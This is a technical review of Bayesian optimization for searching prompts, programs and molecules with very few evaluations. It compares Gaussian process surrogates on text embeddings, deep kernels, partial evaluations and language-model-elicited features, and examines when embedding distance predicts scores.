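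Testing two prompts on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because easy problems raise both scores. But a prompt that scores higher on one set of problems may still score lower on the next, and picking the highest of many scores tends to select one that was partly due to luck.

Noise also reduces what a Gaussian process can learn from each score. If the noise is as large as the spread of true scores (τ = s = 0.03, for example), scoring one prompt lowers the standard deviation at a neighbour with correlation 0.9 to only 77 percent of its original value (√(1 − 0.81/2)), compared with 44 percent without noise. Erratic scores could then mean either a short length scale or a lot of noise, and 25 scores are probably too few to tell which. The searcher can avoid part of this problem by calculating τ from the formula above instead of fitting it.

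### Ten tasks, three models and 25 evaluations

Schneider and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of these surrogates on text. It covers ten tasks, including GSM8K, multiple-choice science questions and unscrambling words, with three models: Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each method ran 30 times on each task-model pair, with a budget of 25 full evaluations. The table gives the average normalized error on held-out test problems (0 for the best prompt in the pool, 1 for the worst).

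| Method | How it chooses prompts | Evaluations | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | at random | full | 0.214 |
| Plain Gaussian process | BERT embedding | full | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2 | index numbers of instruction and examples | full | 0.198 |
| EASE | neural network on embedding | full | 0.195 |
| Gaussian process with principal components | embedding reduced to ten numbers | full | 0.192 |
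| Gaussian process with dimension-scaled priors | embedding | full | 0.185 |
| TRIPLE-SH | no surrogate | partial | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE-GSE | regression models on embedding | partial | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | Gaussian process with a learned kernel | partial | 0.150 |

HbBoPs, Schneider and colleagues' method, has a standard error of 0.005. If the other methods' errors are similarly uncertain, the plain Gaussian process did no better than random search. It also did worse than MIPROv2, which uses only the identity of a prompt's instruction and examples, not their text. Other methods that used the embeddings did better, so the embeddings contained useful information, but the plain Gaussian process couldn't extract it from so few scores.

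### Compressing the embedding

One remedy is to fit the Gaussian process in fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the pool's embeddings vary most, and the searcher keeps only the first few. This requires only the embeddings, not evaluations. With ten components, a kernel with a separate length scale for each has ten to fit instead of 768, and the 45 distances between ten prompts can in principle determine them.

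However, the directions in which the texts vary most may not be the ones that affect the score. If the worked examples in a pool differ in length and subject, the first principal components may mostly describe the examples, and a small change of wording that makes an instruction much clearer might not appear in any of them. Schneider and colleagues plotted the principal components of 250 GSM8K prompts and saw no clear relation between the prompts' closeness and their performance.

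Random projection is simpler still. The searcher multiplies each embedding by a random matrix with m rows to get m new coordinates. This approximately preserves distances, with a typical relative error in squared distance of about √(2/m), or 45 percent with ten coordinates and 14 percent with 100. Unlike principal components, the projection doesn't depend on which texts are in the pool, so it also suits a search that keeps generating new ones. But it only approximates the original distances, so it doesn't help if those distances have little to do with the scores.

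### Dimension-scaled priors

Another remedy keeps all the dimensions but changes what the searcher assumes about the length scale before seeing any scores. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argue that plain Gaussian processes fail because standard priors favour short length scales, which make the objective look too complicated to learn. They let the prior grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, D:

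ln ℓ ~ Normal(√2 + ½ ln D, √3)

Here √3 is the standard deviation. The most probable length scale under this prior is about 0.20 × √D, which is 0.5 in 6 dimensions and 5.7 in 768.

The length scale grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, D, because typical distances between points do. With each coordinate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, two random points have an average squared distance of D/6, which is 128 in 768 dimensions. At that distance, a length scale of 0.5 gives a correlation of exp(−256), or about 10⁻¹¹¹, while a length scale of 5.7 gives about 0.14. The correlation stays about 0.14 in any number of dimensions if the length scale is adjusted this way, because the squared distance and the squared length scale both grow in proportion to D.

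The prior therefore works only with inputs on the scale it assumes. If a searcher leaves the embeddings at length 1 and uses the same default, the typical squared distance is 2 and the correlation is 0.97. The prior then causes the opposite failure, making all texts look alike.

Hvarfner and colleagues also fix s², the variance of the scores before any evidence, at the variance of the measured scores. A search tends to choose points close to good ones, and a small s² fits their scores well. If the searcher refits s² each time, s² can keep shrinking, and σ shrinks with it.

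When the length scale is too short, expected improvement prefers points close to the best one so far, although many researchers had assumed it would explore distant regions. If no two evaluated points are correlated, the next point should have a correlation with the best one of at least 0.54 when the best score is one standard deviation above the average, and at least 0.75 when it is two. A fixed pool may not contain a candidate that close. If all the correlations are practically zero, every untested prompt has the same expected improvement and the choice is arbitrary, which might be why the plain Gaussian process did about as well as random search.

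The fit can also fail to start. Software usually begins with a default length scale and improves it by following the slope of the marginal likelihood. Papenmeier and colleagues found that in high dimensions the slope at the common default of 0.69 is so close to zero that the length scale never moves. They recommend starting at √D/10, which is 2.8 for BERT embeddings. They combined this start with an extra step that proposes candidates near the best points found so far, and matched the performance of the dimension-scaled prior on standard benchmarks without using a prior.

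With few scores, the fitted length scale mostly reflects the prior. In one test, fitting a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian process to a single observation returned the prior's most probable length scale. Another test used a 50-dimensional function and an older prior that favours short length scales, and the estimates stayed near the prior's preferred value even with 1,000 observations. The dimension-scaled prior probably helped on the prompts because it is a good guess, not because 25 scores were enough to learn the length scales.

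### Deep kernels

A deep kernel learns from the scores which differences between texts matter. In HbBoPs, BERT embeds the instruction and the worked examples separately. Each embedding goes through its own small neural network, which reduces it to 32 numbers, and a third network combines the two results into ten numbers. The Gaussian process measures distances between these ten-number vectors. Training adjusts the networks and the kernel together to maximize the marginal likelihood, so prompts with similar scores can move closer together even if BERT placed them far apart.

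This works with surprisingly little data. The third network alone has 2,410 parameters, and the first two have many more. Schneider and colleagues stop training when the likelihood no longer improves, which probably limits overfitting, and even an untrained network reduces the input to ten dimensions. They illustrate the method with a plot in which good prompts lie close together, including prompts not used in training. But they trained that network on 200 scored prompts, eight times as many as the search allows, so the plot shows little about what the network learns from 25.

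A deep kernel may also make σ less trustworthy, because the measured scores now change the distances. If the network learns from a few examples to treat two kinds of instruction as equivalent, it will move them together, and an untested prompt of the second kind will get a low σ. The searcher would then have little reason to test that prompt, even if the network was wrong.

### Cheap partial evaluations

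HbBoPs also saves evaluations by testing weak prompts on only a few problems. TRIPLE-SH uses the simplest version of this idea, successive halving. It starts with the whole pool, scores each prompt on a few problems, discards the worse half, doubles the number of problems for the rest and repeats. On GSM8K, the first stage tests each of the 250 prompts on about 16 problems. The standard error of a prompt's score can be as high as 0.12, so the method can discard a good prompt by chance.

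Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, starting some runs with many prompts and few problems and others with few prompts and many problems. Its first stage on GSM8K tries 128 prompts on about ten problems each, which takes as many model calls as one full evaluation. Ordinary Hyperband picks these prompts at random, but HbBoPs usually picks them with the Gaussian process.

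Schneider and colleagues removed the components of HbBoPs one at a time. From their figures one can calculate how much each reduces the validation error, the normalized error on the problems used in the search, compared with a plain Gaussian process and full evaluations:

| Method | After half the budget | After the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Learned kernel, full evaluations | 19% | 46% |
| Random choice, partial evaluations | 57% | 52% |
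| Learned kernel, partial evaluations | 66% | 67% |

Partial evaluations without a surrogate did better than the learned kernel with full evaluations, especially early on. Adding the kernel to partial evaluations reduced the remaining error by 21 percent after half the budget and 31 percent at the end.

With full evaluations, the learned kernel beat dimension-scaled priors by 19 percent on the validation problems but by only 8 percent on the test problems, which puts the learned kernel's test error at about 0.170. With the full budget, HbBoPs and TRIPLE-SH had practically the same median test error for all three models. After a quarter of the budget, HbBoPs was ahead by 4 to 7 percent, so a good surrogate helps most when the budget is very small.

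Noise explains part of the remaining error. HbBoPs ended with a validation error of 0.029 but a test error of 0.150, so it nearly always found one of the best prompts for the validation problems, but those prompts were often not the best for new problems. A better surrogate couldn't close most of that gap, but using more validation problems might. The test scores are noisy too, because eight of the ten tasks had only 100 test problems.

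Partial evaluations are possible only when the objective is an average over many small tests. A chemist can't run a tenth of a synthesis to get a rough idea of its yield, so laboratory searches depend more on the surrogate.

The comparison may also underestimate plain Gaussian processes because it uses BERT, a 2018 encoder that wasn't trained to place similar texts close together. Schneider and colleagues tried two other encoders, MPNet (test error 0.158) and DistilRoBERTa (0.150), but only in the full method, where the learned kernel can compensate for a poor embedding. A plain Gaussian process might benefit more from a modern encoder.

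### Success in high dimensions

Much recent work suggests that plain Gaussian processes with sensible settings do well in high dimensions. Hvarfner and colleagues tested theirs on five benchmarks with 124 to 6,392 dimensions, such as controlling a simulated robot, and it beat all the specialized methods on three. Defenders of embedding distance can therefore reasonably argue that 768 dimensions are no obstacle.

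However, the benchmarks differ from the prompt search, most obviously in their larger budgets. Hvarfner and colleagues started each search with 30 evaluations, more than the entire budget for prompts, and searches on these benchmarks typically run to 1,000. Papenmeier and colleagues add that two of the most popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales, so methods may be adapting to the benchmarks.

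Papenmeier and colleagues also conclude that success in around 1,000 dimensions comes from local search rather than from a well-fitted surrogate model. The software creates new candidates by changing about 20 coordinates of the best points found so far, so it keeps finding small improvements even when the Gaussian process's predictions are almost uninformative. This doesn't work directly with text, because changing 20 coordinates of an embedding doesn't produce a new prompt. The closest equivalent would be to test the nearest neighbours of the best prompt, or to ask a language model for small variations on it.

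Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, went further and replaced the usual kernel with a linear one. Linear models normally push the search to the edges of the space, so they first mapped the inputs onto a sphere. With 1,000 evaluations, this matched the best existing methods on benchmarks with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. For embeddings that already have length 1, and with one scale for all dimensions, the kernel becomes very simple:

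k(x, x′) = b₀ + b₁ · x·x′, with b₀ + b₁ = 1

The dot product here is the cosine similarity, and the only kernel setting left to fit is the balance between b₀ and b₁, which is attractive when there are only 25 scores. Doumont and colleagues did not test this approach on text, but it strongly outperformed a Gaussian process with dimension-scaled priors in searches for molecules represented by learned vectors, which resemble text embeddings.

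Their results also show that prediction accuracy on held-out texts is not enough to choose a surrogate. On random test points, the linear model predicted worse than the squared-exponential kernel on most benchmarks, yet searches using it did equally well. On the points that a search visited, the two were about equally accurate, but so was an ordinary linear model that performed badly in search.

### BODE-GEN

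*An Exploratory Study of Bayesian Prompt Optimization for Test-Driven Code Generation* (Tomar, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these remedies in a system called BODE-GEN. The system looks for prompts that help a language model write correct programs, and scores each prompt by how well the resulting code does on test cases. Random projections reduce the dimension of the embeddings, and dimension-scaled priors set the length scales in the smaller space. A second language model links points in the embedding space to prompts, so the search isn't limited to a fixed pool.

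The projection leaves fewer settings to learn, and the prior provides a reasonable value for those that the scores can't determine. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, BODE-GEN produced more accurate code than fixed or hand-written prompts with several language models, and did so in relatively few rounds. This is good evidence that a search over embeddings can improve prompts with few evaluations, but weaker evidence that the Gaussian process helps, because a random search that tested the same number of prompts might also have beaten a fixed prompt.

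*Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) argues that a surrogate fitted to standard embeddings, with very few observations in thousands of dimensions, has an uninformative posterior. It replaces the embedding with a small set of features that a language model names.

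## Whether nearby texts have similar scores

Even a well-fitted Gaussian process assumes that texts close together in embedding space have similar scores. If nearby texts can have very different scores, it will make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

### The smoothness condition

The argument for using distance from known inputs relies on a strict form of this assumption, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d, which is useful only if L is small. For programs, L can easily be large. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by replacing its current best whenever x > best. Changing > to < makes it return the smallest number instead. The first version passes every test and scores 1.00, while the second passes only a few trivial tests and scores 0.05. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance between them is 0.14, so L must be at least 6.7. Scores run from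 0 to 1, so with that L the bound doesn't restrict the score of a text more than 0.15 away from a known input.

Similarly worded instructions can also have very different scores. "Explain your reasoning before you answer" and "Do not explain your reasoning before you answer" share nearly all their words, but a model may solve far fewer math problems when given the second.

A Gaussian process needs only a weaker condition, which concerns the average pair:

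E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] = 2s² · (1 − ρ(d))

Here ρ(d) is the kernel's correlation between texts at distance d, and s is the standard deviation of the scores before any evidence. A few sharp jumps don't violate this, but the search can still miss a good text next to a jump. Suppose the average score is 0.50, s = 0.30, and the two programs above have a correlation of 0.99. After testing the wrong program, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.05 for the right one, with σ = 0.04. With κ = 2, the right program's upper confidence bound is 0.14, and an unfamiliar program's is 1.10. Because the search tested a near copy, the Gaussian process confidently underestimates the best program, and the search will avoid it.

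### From a vector back to text

BOPRO, the system that Agarwal and colleagues built, shows what happens when a search depends on this assumption. It runs the usual loop with a Gaussian process but has no fixed pool of candidates, so choosing what to test takes three steps:

1. An optimizer looks for the vector with the highest acquisition value, within limits based on the range of known embeddings.
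2. The searcher finds the past solutions whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that vector (ten for words and molecules, three for programs).
3. A language model sees these solutions as examples and writes new ones.

Steps 2 and 3 are needed because no reliable method turns an arbitrary vector directly into a suitable text. The vector may not be the embedding of any text. Even when it is, trained inversion models can recover the gist of the text but lose details, which is too imprecise for a search in which one word can determine the score. In an example from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal* (2026), a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about the disease's symptoms and treatment.

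Agarwal and colleagues use a search for the hidden word "wordsmith" to illustrate the advantage of choosing examples by distance. The past guesses and their scores are "word" (0.70), "sentence" (0.65), "lock" (0.50) and "metal" (0.49). A greedy method called OPRO shows the language model the two best guesses, "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might instead propose a vector near "lock" and "metal", which could lead the model to "locksmith" and then to "wordsmith".

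However, the new text's embedding may be far from the proposed vector. The model also often repeats old solutions. If several retries fail to produce a new one, BOPRO records the repeated solution's score at the proposed vector, even though no solution was scored there. Agarwal and colleagues found that this reduced repetition, but it also gives the surrogate false data.

InstructZero, one of their baselines, uses Bayesian optimization to adjust a soft prompt instead of showing the model examples. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that goes directly into an open-weight model in place of words. With Llama 3.1 8B, InstructZero found the hidden word in 4 percent of word searches, or 8 percent when the model sampled its answers. Sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt found it in 14 percent, and BOPRO found it in 67 to 77 percent, depending on the acquisition function. Showing the model real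 texts from a promising region therefore worked much better here than steering it with vectors.

### Words, molecules and programs

The main experiments used Mistral Large on three tasks. In the word search, each of 50 problems allowed 1,000 guesses, and every version of BOPRO found the hidden word at least 10 percentage points more often than the greedy method. The greedy method improved quickly and then stalled, while BOPRO kept improving. BOPRO's lead was marginal with GPT-4o.

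The second task was to design molecules that bind to a given protein and have drug-like properties, with 200 proposals for each of 58 proteins. BOPRO's average score was slightly higher than the greedy method's, and it proposed 17 percent fewer invalid molecules. The greedy method proposed longer molecules that took more time to evaluate, and it finished only 12 of the 58 searches in the two days allowed.

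In the third task, the model had to infer the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples and write a program that applies it. BOPRO did worse than the greedy method. It also did worse than repeated sampling, even though the 130 puzzles came from those that repeated sampling had failed to solve in 100 attempts.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether poor exploration was the cause. On puzzles where the opening solutions had low scores, the greedy method got much worse, while one version of BOPRO was among the best methods. They concluded that BOPRO could explore, so they looked for the problem in the embeddings.

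Their diagnostic is a scatter plot in which each point is a pair of solutions to the same problem. The horizontal axis shows the distance between their embeddings, and the vertical axis shows the difference between their scores. Pairs in the upper left are close together but score very differently, so with a good embedding that corner is empty. The corner was largely empty for words but contained many pairs for programs, which made a program's score a poor predictor of its neighbours' scores.

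The plot is good evidence that smoothness failed, but the encoder may not be solely responsible. The scoring rule itself creates jumps. A program's score is the share of cells it gets right, or −1 if its output has the wrong length, so one extra cell can turn a nearly perfect score into the worst possible one. It is also unclear whether the encoder received the code. The paper's main text describes embedding an algorithm's description together with its code, but the template listed for this task contains only the description. If the experiments used that template, two programs with the same description and different code would have had identical embeddings. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not test a better encoder or a gentler scoring rule.

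Scores are also uneven in other searches for programs. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied six algorithm-design tasks and found many local peaks.

### How much the word search proves

The success with words is weaker evidence for embedding distance than it seems, because the score is itself an embedding similarity. The searcher's guess x and the hidden word y each go into the sentence "What is a …?", and the score is the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. If u denotes these embeddings, scaled to length 1, then

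|f(x) − f(x′)| = |(uₓ − uₓ′) · u_y| ≤ |uₓ − uₓ′|

so the smoothness condition holds with L = 1 for any hidden word. The surrogate used a different encoder, which weakens the guarantee, but two encoders that both place similar meanings together will probably agree on most neighbours. Nothing similar guarantees that prompts with similar embeddings are equally accurate, or that similar procedures have similar yields.

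Agarwal and colleagues also chose the surrogate's prior assumptions by eye, plotting its predictions against known scores from a sample problem for each task. Someone with 25 evaluations has no spare scores for this kind of tuning. In the prior they report, the most probable length scale is 1.5. At that length scale, their kernel gives two texts at a distance of 0.5 a correlation of about 0.92, which suits the word search but is far too high for programs that one character can break.

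High dimension may not be the main obstacle. When Agarwal and colleagues reduced the word embeddings to ten principal components, the success rate fell by nearly 40 percentage points. In Schneider and colleagues' prompt search, the same reduction improved on the plain Gaussian process. These results are compatible because reducing dimensions helps when the kernel is badly set and the discarded directions matter little, but similarity to a hidden word can depend on any direction. For the word search, the full embedding was clearly better when the length scale was suitable.

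### Negation and small edits

Tests of encoders on small edits suggest the problem is not confined to BOPRO. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth placed both equally close. One encoder gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. Across a larger set of sentence pairs, the negation was closer than a near-perfect paraphrase in about 23 percent of cases, and closer than an only roughly equivalent sentence in 52 percent.

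Studies differ on how hard negation is to detect. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation misled encoders in 29 percent of cases, while replacing a word with a more general one accounted for about 9 percent of their errors. But *ALEE* (2026), which covers many languages, found that negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. Swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with its opposite, was harder to detect.

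Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that uses embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", where the two sentences had a similarity of 0.96. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantity were harder to detect than negation. This matters for written laboratory procedures, where a changed dose or temperature can decide the result.

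Part of the difficulty is that a reversal usually changes only a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. This suggests that these encoders represent the difference in meaning, though the test sets were small and came from one project. But a searcher who uses raw distance compares texts that aren't matched this way, and refining a good prompt produces small edits, which move an embedding least.

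In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) ran the most careful test on code. They paired each of 939 correct Python functions with up to four copies, each with one deliberate bug, and ran the code to confirm that every copy failed at least one test. Encoders then ranked the functions by similarity to a description of the task. The best encoder put a correct function first 99 percent of the time without the buggy copies, but only 33 percent of the time with them. A random choice among the five versions would be correct 20 percent of the time. Across 23 encoder configurations, a buggy copy was at least as similar to the description as the correct function in 44 percent of comparisons. The rate was highest, at 48 percent, when the bug was a wrong comparison operator. Adding more bugs to the same function made little difference.

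This test compares code with a description, but two other papers measured distances between programs. *CreativeBench* (2026) edited programs without changing their behaviour, and *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared functions before and after security fixes, such as an added boundary check. The table gives the distances as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Change | Distance |
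|---|---|
| Renaming one variable | 0.0008 |
| Reformatting | 0.0045 |
| Adding a short comment | 0.0075 |
| Fixing a security flaw | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Adding several hundred characters of comments | 0.033 |
| Using another model's solution to the same task | 0.081 |

Adding long comments that don't affect what a program does can apparently move its embedding about as far as a fix that changes its behavior. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different encoders.

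Better encoders for searching code may not solve this. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) found that the encoders best at finding code by function respond least to changes in implementation, and that many of them largely ignore changes in control flow. Ignoring such changes is useful when the behaviour stays the same, but it can also prevent an encoder from distinguishing a bug in a condition from a harmless rewrite. Training might help more. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned encoders on contrasting examples to make them more sensitive to negation, and Cao achieved a similar improvement by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation. A searcher can use such methods only after deciding which differences affect the score.

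### General and domain-specific embeddings

The kind of text an encoder was trained on also affects which texts it embeds close together. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, tested this on the design of molecules for batteries, drugs, lasers and other uses. They wrote each molecule as a string of characters, took its embedding from a language model and ran Bayesian optimization over a fixed pool of molecules.

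Embeddings from the general models T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2 tended to do worse than fingerprints, which are lists of 1,024 bits that record which structural fragments a molecule contains. Embeddings from models trained on chemistry generally did better than both. Size mattered less. MolFormer, with 44 million parameters, slightly outperformed a chemistry version of T5 with 220 million, though MolFormer had also seen about three times as many molecules. Retraining a small part of the model on the measured scores in every round helped on most problems but made results worse on one.

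Those general models are now old, and *BoChemian* had reported a more favourable result for embeddings from ordinary open-source models. It described chemical reactions in words, which resemble the training data of such models more than molecular strings do. But *Large Discovery Models* (2026) repeats the conclusion that language models help with molecules mainly when they are trained on chemistry and used to produce embeddings. A specialized encoder does not guarantee success, since BOPRO used MolFormer for its molecule searches and gained only slightly.

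Kristiadi and colleagues also found that the small chemistry model with a Bayesian surrogate did better than GPT-4's sampled predictions and cost much less. But in Ramos and colleagues' later catalyst searches, GPT-4o did about as well as a Gaussian process on embeddings.

### How smooth prompt scores are

Prompts seem to fall somewhere between words and programs. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) found that nearby prompts tended to perform alike, but that slight changes could still shift the score a lot. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured the relationship on three tasks, using 58 to 96 prompts per task from their own prompt searches. They estimated how the correlation between scores falls with cosine distance:

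| Task | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Tasks in everyday apps | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 0.86 | 0.64 |

In a Gaussian process without noise, testing a neighbour with a correlation of 0.86 halves σ, but testing one with a correlation of 0.56 reduces it by only 17 percent. Embedding distance could therefore be quite useful on the third task, but on the first two it would help only with very close neighbours.

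Whether nearby prompts have similar scores also depends on how the prompts are generated. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) scored two sets of about 1,000 prompts for finding errors in statements. In the first set, which filled a fixed template with every combination of ten error types, the correlation between scores fell steadily with distance. In the second, which came from an algorithm that rewards novelty, the correlation peaked at intermediate distances. The usual kernels can't represent this peak because they always give the closest pairs the highest correlation. However, the template prompts all scored close to 50 percent, so we can learn little from their smooth pattern about finding a much better prompt.

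A searcher can also make the objective smoother. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) judges a prompt partly by how well its paraphrases perform, which favours prompts that don't depend on exact wording. Averaging over paraphrases should reduce sudden jumps in score, but a budget of 25 evaluations would cover only five prompts if five versions of each were tested on the full set of problems.

### A check on existing evaluations

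A searcher can test the smoothness assumption on texts that already have scores, without any new evaluations. The method that Zhu and colleagues used comes from geology and is called a semivariogram. For pairs of texts at about distance d, with measured scores aᵢ and aⱼ, it computes

γ(d) = average of ½(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

If scores follow a Gaussian process, this average equals s²(1 − ρ(d)) + τ², where τ² is the noise variance. A simple version of the check goes as follows:

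1. Embed every scored text and compute the distance between each pair.
2. Sort the pairs by distance and divide them into a few groups of equal size.
3. Compute γ for each group and for all pairs together.
4. Subtract the noise variance, which is the square of a score's standard error, from each value.
5. Divide the result for the closest group by the result for all pairs, and subtract the ratio from 1. This roughly estimates the correlation between close neighbours.
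6. Shuffle the scores among the texts many times and repeat the calculation, to see how often chance alone gives an equally high correlation.

Suppose γ is 0.0006 for the closest pairs and 0.0016 for all pairs, and the noise variance is 0.00016, as it would be for a prompt with 70 percent accuracy on 1,319 problems. Subtracting the noise variance from both values of γ leaves 0.00044 and 0.00144, so the estimated correlation is 1 − 0.00044/0.00144, or about 0.69. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a correlation that high, the searcher has some reason to trust distance.

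Ten opening scores give only 45 pairs, and those pairs share texts, so the check would detect only a strong relationship. Even 25 scores may not be enough to tell whether nearby texts have similar scores. The scored texts should also resemble the ones the search will consider next, since Hintze's two sets of prompts gave such different results.

An average can hide sharp jumps in score between nearby texts, so the searcher should also draw Agarwal and colleagues' scatter plot and read the pairs in its upper left corner, which are close together but have very different scores. If the texts in these pairs differ by a "not", a number or an operator, the encoder is probably missing something that matters to the score. The searcher can check for this weakness before scoring anything. For each of several candidates, they can write a harmless paraphrase and a small but damaging edit, then see whether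 the encoder places the damaging edit closer to the original than the paraphrase.

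## The case for building the uncertainty estimate for each task

A general-purpose encoder fixes the distances between texts before the search has scored anything, so those distances can't reflect what the objective rewards. The variance of a language model's sampled predictions can change with past scores, but it doesn't reliably fall where evidence has accumulated. Some researchers therefore favour using the task's own scores to learn which differences between texts matter, then measuring uncertainty based on those differences.

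The best argument for this approach comes from the failures of general embeddings. For example, an encoder may place an instruction to explain the reasoning close to an instruction not to. If the searcher instead rates prompts from 0 to 1 on how strongly they ask for reasoning, the two are at opposite ends of the scale, and testing one no longer gives the other a low uncertainty estimate. A few such ratings could replace hundreds of embedding dimensions and leave far fewer length scales to fit. But the searcher has to find the right ratings using the same few scores that guide the search.

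### Asking a language model for features

HbBoPs learns which differences matter by training a neural network on the scores. ReElicit, a system that Lin and colleagues at Meta present in *Embedding by Elicitation*, asks a language model to name them. It searches for system prompts, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before every conversation, when each prompt yields only one overall score, such as user satisfaction in a live test. A search with 30 evaluations works as follows:

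1. A language model writes five varied prompts, and the searcher scores them.
2. The model reads all the prompts and scores so far and proposes features that might explain the differences. Each feature is a scale from 0 to 1 with a description of both ends. The model does this five times, which gives five candidate sets of features.
3. The model rates every prompt on every feature without seeing the scores. A set typically has two or three features, so each prompt becomes a point in two or three dimensions.
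4. The searcher checks how well each set predicts held-out scores and keeps the best one. From the second round on, the previous round's set also competes.
5. The searcher fits a Gaussian process to the ratings and the 5 to 25 available scores, and a version of expected improvement picks five target points.
6. For each target, the model writes prompts, rates them and revises the closest one to reduce the largest gaps, with up to ten drafts in all.
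7. The searcher scores the five new prompts and returns to step 2, for five rounds in total.

In one search, the task was to tell which of two statements was sarcastic. The model first proposed two features: how explicitly a prompt lists cues for sarcasm, and how much it stresses the speaker's intent and the audience's interpretation. By the fifth round, the model had added a feature for avoiding too much attention to intent and context. It had at first predicted that such attention would help, and the scores seem to have changed that prediction. The squared error on held-out scores fell from 0.061 to 0.012, though the surrogate also had five times as many scores by then.

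ReElicit adds few model calls compared with the number needed for scoring. With these settings, it makes at most about 580 calls to name features, rate prompts and write drafts, while scoring 30 prompts on 250 questions each takes 7,500.

A bigger problem is that the Gaussian process computes σ as if the features captured everything that affects the score. Suppose two prompts have identical ratings but score 0.50 and 0.70, because only one of them specifies an answer format and the model hasn't named that feature. The Gaussian process can only treat the difference as noise. As the search tests more prompts with these ratings, σ shrinks towards zero for untested prompts with the same ratings, although their true scores could still be 0.50 or 0.70.

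The check in step 4 offers limited protection, because the model is given the held-out scores before it names the features. With only five scores, a feature can also match them by chance. If ten features were pure noise, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at least one would order five prompts exactly by score, forwards or backwards.

### Ten tasks with 30 evaluations

Lin and colleagues compared ReElicit with four other methods that use a language model to write prompts. APE writes them from the task description alone and ignores past scores. OPRO shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for better ones. PromptBreeder, an evolutionary method, rewrites and combines high-scoring prompts. TextGrad has the model criticize the best prompt and write improved versions. All the methods started with the same five prompts and had the same budget, with one score per prompt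 as feedback. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. The table gives the accuracy of the best prompt each method found, averaged over 30 runs.

| Task | ReElicit | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.833 | 0.833 (PromptBreeder) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.571 | 0.595 (APE) |
| Boolean expressions | 0.768 | 0.719 (APE) |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 0.551 | 0.532 (TextGrad) |
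| Tracking swapped objects | 0.204 | 0.205 (OPRO) |
| Questions about a table | 0.441 | 0.439 (OPRO) |
| Causal judgement | 0.584 | 0.571 (OPRO) |
| Logical fallacies | 0.581 | 0.582 (OPRO) |
| Sarcasm | 0.551 | 0.554 (TextGrad) |
| Adjective order | 0.796 | 0.802 (PromptBreeder) |

ReElicit was clearly ahead on Boolean expressions, ambiguous pronouns and causal judgement. On the other seven tasks it was statistically tied with the best method, although another method had a higher average on five of them. The largest of those gaps was on MMLU, where APE did better without using any scores.

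ReElicit's advantage is its consistency. Its average over the ten tasks is 0.588, against 0.573 for APE, 0.568 for OPRO, about 0.55 for TextGrad and 0.54 for PromptBreeder. On the same task and run, it beat APE about 70 percent of the time and lost 22 percent. The three rivals that use past scores did no better on average than APE, so simply showing a language model a few scores may not help much.

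These are accuracies on the questions that guided the search, so some of the small differences might disappear on new questions.

### A bound on the cost of imperfect features

Lin and colleagues also prove how much a search can lose by using imperfect features. They assume that an ideal set of coordinates exists in which the score changes smoothly. If x* is the best prompt and x is the one the search chooses, then

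f(x*) − f(x) ≤ δ + 2BLη

Here η is the largest distance between any prompt's position under the named features and its ideal position. The score changes by at most BL per unit of distance in the ideal coordinates, where B and L are constants. δ is how far x falls short of the best prompt under the closest approximation of the objective that the named features allow.

Suppose BL = 0.5, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The approximation can be wrong by at most BLη, or 0.025, for any prompt. If the best prompt has a true score of 0.80, its approximate score may be only 0.775. The search may then settle for a prompt with an approximate score of 0.765 and a true score of only 0.74. The total loss is 0.06, which matches the formula. With η = 0.20, the bound on the loss is 0.21, far larger than the differences between methods in the table.

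A searcher can't measure any of these quantities, because η, B and L depend on the ideal coordinates, which are unknown, and δ refers to the best possible approximation over all prompts. The searcher has only a Gaussian process fitted to at most 25 scores. The bound contains neither σ nor the number of evaluations, so it doesn't imply that the uncertainty estimates are accurate or that 30 evaluations are enough.

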